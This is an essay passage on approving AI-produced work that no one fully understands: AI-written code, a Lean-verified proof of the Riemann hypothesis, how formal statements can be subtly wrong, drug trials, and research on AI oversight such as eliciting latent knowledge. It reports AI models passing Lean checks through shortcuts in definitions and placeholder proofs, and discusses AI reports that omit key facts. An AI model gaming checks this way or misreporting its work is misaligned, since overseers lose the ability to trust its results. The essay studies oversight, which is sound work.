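If close reading is an important safeguard, defects should rise when people do less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. Reviewers handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment, but reverts (changes that somebody later undid) and later fixes stayed flat. This is the best evidence for the defenders of unread code, because it follows the same organisation as its reviews became less thorough. However, it covers only one company, and reverts and fixes reflect only the faults that somebody has found.

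Evidence from public code is also somewhat reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five coding agents with those by people in popular repositories. The agents' changes contained warning signs of security problems no more often than human changes and needed no more follow-up work per line. But the agents varied widely: relative to the same baseline, the odds of a later revert were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The overall result may also be good because people gave the agents small, well-defined tasks, in which case it would not extend to larger ones.

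Other data are less favourable. *Beyond Code Generation*, the 2025 report by the software delivery research programme DORA, associates AI use with faster but less stable delivery. The headline findings of Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* are declining quality and accelerating incidents. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it too stands to gain from such findings.

An earlier Faros study, from 2025, can be read as showing better or worse quality, depending on whether bugs are counted per pull request or in total. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that, among the study's more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If both figures are totals, the number of bugs per pull request fell by about 45%, even though the average pull request was more than twice as long. A manager could fairly call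 that an improvement in quality. Naito argues that the absolute number of failures matters where errors do severe harm, and on that measure the teams got slightly worse. Bugs per pull request is probably the right measure for a shopping site, but software that controls relays should be judged by its total failures.

None of these figures isolates the effect of reading, because the companies changed their tools, their tests and the amount of code at the same time. A company could measure the effect on its own code by randomly choosing which changes a person reads closely, putting all changes through the same tests, and counting the incidents that follow. Suppose 2% of unread changes cause an incident and close reading would prevent 39% of those. The company would need about 4,100 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about two months at 1,000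 changes a week. To detect the same reduction in a disastrous fault that occurs in one change in 100,000, it would need about eight million changes in each group, which would take roughly 300 years at that rate.

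## Approving proofs and scientific claims that no one understands

In November 2026, mathematicians approved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written as a program of 17 million lines that none of them had read in full. They had much better grounds for approving it than a reviewer with dozens of pull requests waiting has for approving code. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number whose real part is ½.

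Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It is written for the proof assistant Lean and came with a four-page announcement, but no full version for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge put the written version at 60,000 pages, after admitting that his first figure of over 250,000 was a joke. Reading the Lean code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

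Even so, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the statement.

### What a proof assistant establishes

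A proof in Lean has to account for every step, including the small ones that journal proofs mostly leave out because other mathematicians can supply them. The author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof, and Lean expands the proof into a full record of the steps. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel then checks this record against the rules of logic.

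Suppose the library contains a proof that the square of every even number is even, and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel, the program that checks proofs, will accept the two together as a proof that 6² is even. If someone combines the first with a proof that 9 is odd, the kernel rejects the combination because the first proof applies only to even numbers. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the kernel is deliberately small so that people can audit it.

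A person therefore doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to judge the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof assumes. The Lean reference manual describes a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem. The manual names three axioms as standard, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. If the command lists "sorryAx", the proof is incomplete, usually because someone used the placeholder "sorry", which tells Lean to assume a missing part.

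This leaves very little to read for the Riemann hypothesis. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and quotes the statement it proves. The statement is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is a negative even number or 1. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

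### How a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate doesn't show that a statement means what its reader thinks it means. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post states this in two lines of Lean for all "natural numbers". In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

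That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Slips that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes like 11 and 13 that differ by two. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```lean
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
```

The intended meaning is that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. But the arrow means "if … then", so the code requires only a p for which *if* p is larger than N, *then* p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = 0 always works, because 0 is never larger than N, so the condition never applies. The kernel would accept a one-line proof. Replacing the arrow with "and" (∧) restores the intended statement, which is a famously hard problem.

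An honest AI could make this mistake, and AI models do take such shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because those 19 used a placeholder where a proof was missing.

A proof of a long statement is some evidence that the statement was formulated correctly. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that they are correct. This reasoning is sound for errors that would have made the theorem false, but not for errors that would have made it trivial.

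*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains why a machine alone can't check that a formal statement matches the intended question. To compare the statement with a question in ordinary words, a machine needs a formal version of the question. Someone then has to decide whether that version is faithful, which is the original problem again. Eventually a person has to judge whether some formal sentence means what mathematicians had in mind. Software can make that person's task much smaller, though, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

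### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

The Xena Project's post, published eight days before Alpöge's proof, sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem. The joint statement answers them one by one:

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Lean has checked a different theorem | The statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
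| Does the code compile? | Lean has never accepted the whole proof | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The proof adds an assumption, or the code changes what the statement means | Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

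To answer the third question, the communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, so that nothing in Alpöge's code could alter the statement's meaning. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that can't execute code, in case the original contained something malicious.

The worry about bugs is justified. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that appeared in July 2026. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. Lean detected no gaps in it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which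 any statement can be proved. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

A second checker can miss the same false proof as the first. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that nanoda, a checker that other programmers had written separately, also failed to detect the false proof. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, offer a better guarantee, because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker can't accept a false proof, although someone has to check those formal proofs too. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would now have to exploit faults in several programs, including two that people built specifically to rule such faults out.

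### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most AI-generated mathematics gets much less attention than Alpöge's proof, which occupied a whole community for a day. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems after giving its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Xena Project says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but DeMillo and Lipton count only 162 as machine-verified.

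The first question rules out some of these. Of the 290 theorems that the Xena Project counts as having Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an approver would be wrong to assume that Lean had checked a paper's main result just because the paper came with Lean code.

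In mid-November, many of the papers had still not been through all four tests, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". This check is useful and was done by someone who couldn't have judged the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the statements in the Lean proofs match the papers.

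Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day. The Xena Project attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time even if it made no difference. If the same sign error ran through all three papers, they should be counted as one case.

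The statements are harder to check in newer fields, where Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 and found 20.6 MB of proofs but only 55.6 KB of statements. A person therefore has to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the material. But those statements introduce 218 new definitions, and someone has to check that each one matches the term's usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the work as reviewed by AI agents.

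One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, set off a dispute that was still unresolved four weeks later. A critic argued that the groups in the counterexample fail a condition that the conjecture requires. The formal statement includes that condition, with its standard definition, and Lean accepted a proof that the groups satisfy it. The critic could therefore be right only if another definition was wrong or Lean's kernel had failed. To settle this, a specialist would need to read 223 lines containing 22 local definitions, and very few people know both the field and Lean. By contrast, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, five mathematicians published on the same day a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves.

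An approver can also go wrong by treating a Lean proof as confirmation of the paper that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. An approver who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have approved an incorrect argument.

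Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the matching estimate in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate in her own work is relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

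### Earlier proofs that people could not check

Mathematicians faced a milder form of this problem long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the long debate that followed over whether a proof counts if no human can survey it. The problem was milder because people understood the strategy and needed the computer only to carry it out.

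In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After several years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. The formalisation didn't make the proof easier to understand, but it allowed a computer to carry out and repeat the checking that the referees could not complete.

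People still had to judge whether the statement Flyspeck proved was the intended one. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a later reader noticed that the bound on density inside a ball of radius r contains an error term, c/r, whose constant c may depend on the arrangement. The intended statement has one constant for all arrangements. Because c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, the weaker version still implies that no arrangement has a density above 74% in the long run, which is enough to prove the conjecture. But the mismatch occurred in one of the most careful formalisations ever done, and the kernel could not detect it.

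### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

DeMillo and Lipton would not approve proofs that no one understands. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read it, criticise it and use it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof, because it conveys only whether the theorem has been verified. They also object that nobody can be sure the formal statement is right, and that trusting Lean means trusting a long chain of software.

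The objection about statements is a good one against work like the Connes counterexample, but it has little force against the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted that statement before the proof existed. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly an interesting theorem, so a formal proof of it contradicts their prediction. They include the AI model that found the argument in their chain of software, but it doesn't belong there, because the kernel checks the steps regardless of where they came from. The rest of the chain does require trust, but so does a panel of referees, and Hales's referees were only 99% certain that his proof was correct.

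In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede say they think proofs are special because a mathematician can, in principle, check one herself without taking anybody's word for it, which requires the proof to be intelligible. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and doesn't claim to know them until he has studied them and convinced himself.

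The word "authority" seems a little strong, because anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a fast computer can repeat one of the checks on the Riemann proof in under four minutes, by Sutherland's measurements. A sceptic can also write her own checker. Nobody can rerun an expert's judgement in this way. But Friedman is right that repeating the check wouldn't show her why the theorem holds.

Others are content with the answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, accepts that we don't know how or why the hypothesis is true but considers it safe to say we know that it is. For some purposes, that is enough. Alpöge's code also proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians already knew that if this statement is true, a computer can determine with certainty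 whether a 300-digit number is prime by running at most about 950,000 quick tests. A programmer can now rely on that method without understanding the proof.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the approver specifies what she is approving. A Lean proof that passes the four tests is better evidence that a theorem is true than almost any referee's report, but it gives an editor very little help in deciding whether mathematicians can learn something from the paper. Establishing that a theorem is true and understanding its proof can also happen at different times. Within a day of Alpöge's release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had mapped the argument into 14 components, as a first step toward understanding it.

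Some mathematicians want to make understanding a condition of publication. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Terence Tao, who would treat a proof as "incomplete" if nobody can explain it properly, even when a proof assistant has confirmed every step. He would not publish a result whose authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to this. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work, and no author may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

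The video tests the author more than the theorem. An author can give a clear talk about a false result, as people did long before AI, and Alpöge's proof might well fail the test although it is correct. Making the video may still catch some errors, because people often find a gap when they explain an argument aloud. It also gives reviewers someone who can answer questions, which the programmers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted from a pull request.

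### Approving empirical claims without understanding them

In *AI is turning math into a science*, the science writer Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians were "telescope and astronomer in one" until AI began to separate the two roles. Scientists have long relied on external instruments, but they have no proof-checking kernel to certify what the instruments show. If an AI claims that a new drug prevents strokes, a computer can check its arithmetic, but the claim also depends on how human bodies react to the drug, which nobody can derive from axioms.

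Regulators nevertheless approve drugs that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works. Regulators rely instead on clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients at random to receive the drug or a placebo, so that the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. The researchers choose the outcome in advance and compare the groups at the end. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the drug probably caused it, whatever the mechanism.

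The trial therefore replaces a prediction based on the mechanism, and is often more reliable. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. An approver who understood this mechanism would have approved the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of them, and 63 of the 755 patients who received a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

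A trial's error rates are also known in advance, which is rare for an approval. In a typical design, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial, and a drug with the expected effect has a 90% chance. If the regulator approves whatever passes, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.025 / 0.9, or about 0.028. If half of the drugs that reach this stage don't work, only about 2.7% of those that pass will be useless. Requiring drugs to pass a second independent trial would reduce the ratio to about 0.0008. By comparison, the ratio for Anthropic's classifier was 0.11 on plainly dangerous commands.

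These figures apply only to the outcome the researchers chose to measure. The heart drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so they would have passed a trial that measured those. Choosing the outcome is the regulator's equivalent of checking a formal statement, and it requires someone who knows what patients need.

Trials are also poor at detecting rare and delayed harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000, or 1,000 people if a million took the drug. The painkiller rofecoxib reached the market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months. Researchers may exclude pregnant women or people who take several other medicines, and the results may not hold for them. Knowing a drug's mechanism can suggest which patients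 and harms to watch.

Approval after a trial also covers only the drug researchers tested. If a chemist alters the molecule, the earlier results no longer show whether it is safe, and the company has to collect new evidence. If an AI redesigned a treatment every month, each version would need its own trial, and researchers might need years to learn whether it had worked.

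## Why an honest AI does not restore the safeguard

An approver who has no proof to check and no time for a trial can still ask the AI whether its plan is good. An honest AI will tell her what it believes, and if it is also very capable, its opinion may be the best evidence anyone has. The grid director could read the AI's report on the relay scheme, find it convincing and sign. That may well be the right decision, but her signature would add no safety beyond what the AI's recommendation already provided. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if she can "independently see into the loop", which a director who has only the AI's report cannot do.

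### An approval based only on the AI's report

The director can't judge the scheme, so she bases her decision on the report. A fault in the scheme can change her decision only by changing what the AI writes. Given the same report, she is as likely to approve a bad scheme as a good one. Anyone who has read the report therefore learns nothing more about the scheme from her approval.

In symbols, let R be the report and A the approval. The assumption is that P(A | R, bad) = P(A | R), and Bayes' rule then gives:

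P(bad | R, A) = P(A | R, bad) × P(bad | R) / P(A | R)

= P(A | R) × P(bad | R) / P(A | R) = P(bad | R)

However strict the director is, her approval adds no evidence beyond what is in the AI's report. This is true whether she rejects every scheme whose report mentions a doubt or rejects one scheme in ten at random. Her approval can inform someone who hasn't seen the report, because it suggests that the report was favourable. But a board that has both the AI's recommendation and her signature has only one piece of evidence that the scheme works, and may easily count it as two.

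The proof doesn't depend on whether the AI is honest. Honesty does affect P(bad | R), the probability that a plan is bad given the AI's report, because a favourable report is better evidence when it comes from an honest and capable AI than when it comes from a dishonest one. An honest AI therefore makes a bad plan less likely to reach the approver, but it doesn't make her any better at stopping a bad plan that does reach her.

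Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 plans, of which 20 (2%) are bad:

| What the approver does | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves whatever the AI recommends | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Relies on the report but rejects one plan in ten at random | 18 | 882 | 2.0% |
| Independently catches 30% of the bad plans and rejects no good ones | 14 | 980 | 1.4% |
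| Independently catches 30% of the bad plans and rejects 5% of the good ones | 14 | 931 | 1.5% |

Even a catch rate of 30% can be worth a lot when bad plans are expensive. If a good plan saves €10 million and a bad one costs €500 million, as in the earlier relay example, approving everything the AI recommends loses an average of €0.2 million per plan. With the approver in the last row, the average is a gain of about €2.3 million per plan, even though she rejects 49 good plans to stop six bad ones.

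An honest AI recommends a bad plan only when it fails to recognise that the plan is bad, so the 30% has to be a share of those plans. An approver who catches 30% of a junior engineer's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of them. For example, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed than of dangerous commands in general.

### What an honest report can leave out

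The AI may be sincerely wrong. If its model of the grid leaves out the effect of frost on the older breakers, and it hasn't noticed, it will honestly tell the director that the scheme works in winter. It could also tell her how confident it is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and larger models did this better. But if the AI is right 98% of the time when it says it is 98% sure, one such plan in 50 is bad, and the director doesn't know which.

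An honest report can also omit important details. A 20-page report on 4,000 relays has to leave out almost everything, and the AI has to guess what the director would want to know. Suppose the scheme keeps the region connected during certain faults by leaving one valley without power for six hours instead of two. The AI truthfully reports that the average power cut will be a third shorter, and puts the valley's longer power cut in an appendix. A plan is also a summary of what an AI will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

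The director could ask about anything the report omits, but only if she thinks of it. Suppose the new scheme opens and closes the breakers so often that they will wear out in eight years instead of 20. The AI would say so if anyone asked, but the director asks only about blackouts and the cost of installation, and nobody from the maintenance department is there to ask about wear.

Finally, the AI may pursue a goal that the company should not have given it. Suppose the company asked for a scheme that minimises the number of customers who lose power. In its records, a hospital with one meter counts as one customer, so the scheme cuts off the hospital to keep power on in a street of 30 houses. The AI has done what the company asked, and a more capable AI would do it more thoroughly. Testing the scheme against the company's request would not reveal the problem, because the request is wrong.

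The AI doesn't know about the frost, so it can't warn the director about it, but it does know about the valley, the breakers and the hospital, any of which might change her mind. Much of the research on supervising AI is about getting such information to the person who has to decide.

### Do explanations help?

One remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendation, so that the approver can reject the plan if the explanation doesn't make sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an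 explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. They could read the reviews themselves, so their decisions contained information that the AI's answer did not. People who also saw an explanation of the answer got 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains in accuracy when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

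The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to trust it less. That would fit the other results, but they did not test it separately.

People do catch more errors when an explanation makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

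In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the path saves. Checking the path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one.

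The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

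A real plan may have no equivalent of the blue path. The researchers' software had to detect that the path crossed a wall in order to colour it, and an honest AI that could detect this would not have suggested the exit. The colouring is a separate check shown on the same screen. The mazes were also easier to check than most plans, because anyone can see that a line goes through a wall.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier research, including the two studies above. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people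 did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld probably knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern shouldn't be taken at face value. Still, it is what one would expect, because most of the explanations described how the AI had reached its answer, and an AI can reach a wrong answer through sensible steps. In one of their examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, then ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive, and its explanation highlights the praise, which shows why the AI chose that answer but not that the answer is wrong.

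Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the AI's reasoning, matters little compared with whether the reader can use it to check the answer. Honesty makes an explanation faithful but doesn't make it checkable, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that honesty will make approval work. Checkable explanations, however, can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly but gives explanations that people can check perfectly. It would raise the accuracy of someone who gets 80% right alone to 82%, because she could accept its few correct answers and ignore the rest.

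A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the question is which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would not help, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are. They expect that the shortest paths to all three would help, but a person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. The grid director has a similar problem with any claim that a scheme is the best one available.

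More recent evidence suggests that people often don't check even when they could. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained each of its answers, and participants still followed most of the wrong ones, although many puzzles of this kind are easier to check than to solve. These results show that an explanation is not enough to make people check. They don't show whether explanations make people check less, because the study did not compare answers with and without them.

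The director should therefore ask for evidence that her engineers can check, such as the order in which the relays would act for each fault on a list. The engineers could trace that order on a map and would probably notice if a hospital lost power. But the AI may have no such evidence for how the scheme would behave in a storm unlike any the region has had. It could explain its reasoning, but the director would again have to decide whether the explanation sounded right.

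### Getting an AI to say what it knows

Paul Christiano describes the choice approvers face when they can't follow an AI's explanation. Suppose an AI wants to design a particle accelerator in a particular way and gives an inscrutable argument from physics. The approvers can sign off and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

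Christiano's proposed solution is "informed oversight", in which the overseer can find out everything the AI knows about how good a proposed action is. She doesn't need to be able to design the accelerator herself. But giving her all the AI's data isn't enough, because she may not be able to draw the same conclusions from it as the AI does.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this aim into a specific research problem. The report describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. For each sequence of actions it might take, the AI predicts what a camera will show, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief and another might let the thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond,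 but both predicted videos show the diamond still on its pedestal.

To predict the second video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the thief would tamper with the camera. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get a truthful answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras instead, but wanted a method that would still work if the AI's plans became sophisticated enough to defeat every sensor.

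Training an AI to answer questions truthfully in simple cases, where people know what happened, may not make it answer truthfully in complicated ones, because two different ways of answering would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the room. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, which never happens in the training cases. Developers can't train on cases where people are wrong because they don't know the right answers.

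A human simulator would be useless to the grid director. It would tell her that the scheme was safe if she would have concluded this from the evidence she could understand, and she would approve the scheme because the AI had said so. An honest AI says what it believes, so it can't be a human simulator. Research on eliciting latent knowledge is partly an attempt to build an honest AI, which the director already has.

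Even an AI built to tell the director everything has to use terms she understands. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's. The relay AI may model the grid with quantities that engineers have no words for. It can probably tell the director whether the hospital will lose power, because its concept of a hospital is much the same as hers. It may have more difficulty telling her whether the network is "stable" in the sense she means.

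ARC limited its goal to "straightforward" questions with unambiguous answers. These would include how long the valley will be without power, but not whether keeping the rest of the region connected justifies the outage. The frost problem would also remain even if the method worked perfectly, because no method can elicit knowledge the AI doesn't have.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding why it was hard. A contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded a total of $274,000 for the better ones. ARC now works mainly on the more basic problem of explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, without relying on samples of that behaviour.

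The part of ARC's current programme closest to the diamond example is "mechanistic anomaly detection", which aims to recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reason, as when a video shows a diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has yet turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now back at ARC as executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

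Others are working on more immediate methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will learn to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. *MechELK* (2026) looks for hidden knowledge in a model's internal features, then tests whether those features affect its answers. The test produces 34% fewer false positives than simpler methods. If such methods succeed, they will give approvers much better reports. An approver who relies entirely on a better report will make better decisions, but her approval will still add nothing to the report.

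### When the AI volunteers its doubts

An honest AI can raise problems without being asked. It could begin its report with the hospital and mention the valley and the worn breakers on the first page. If it notices that it has no data on the older breakers in a hard frost, it could say so. It could keep looking for faults after the director approves the plan, and ask her to go back to the old scheme if the breakers are slow on the first cold nights. If it understands that she relied on its report, her approval won't make it more confident in the relay settings. An AI like this would be far safer than one that answered only what people asked, and it would avoid most of the omissions described above.

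The experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that an AI's confidence can help show where it is likely to be wrong. For each kind of review, they divided the 50 items into two halves by the AI's confidence. The less confident half contained seven of its eight mistakes. The AI was therefore wrong on 16% of all the reviews but on only 4% of those in the more confident half.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. The grid director's task is easier in this respect because she can keep the old scheme without finding a better one.

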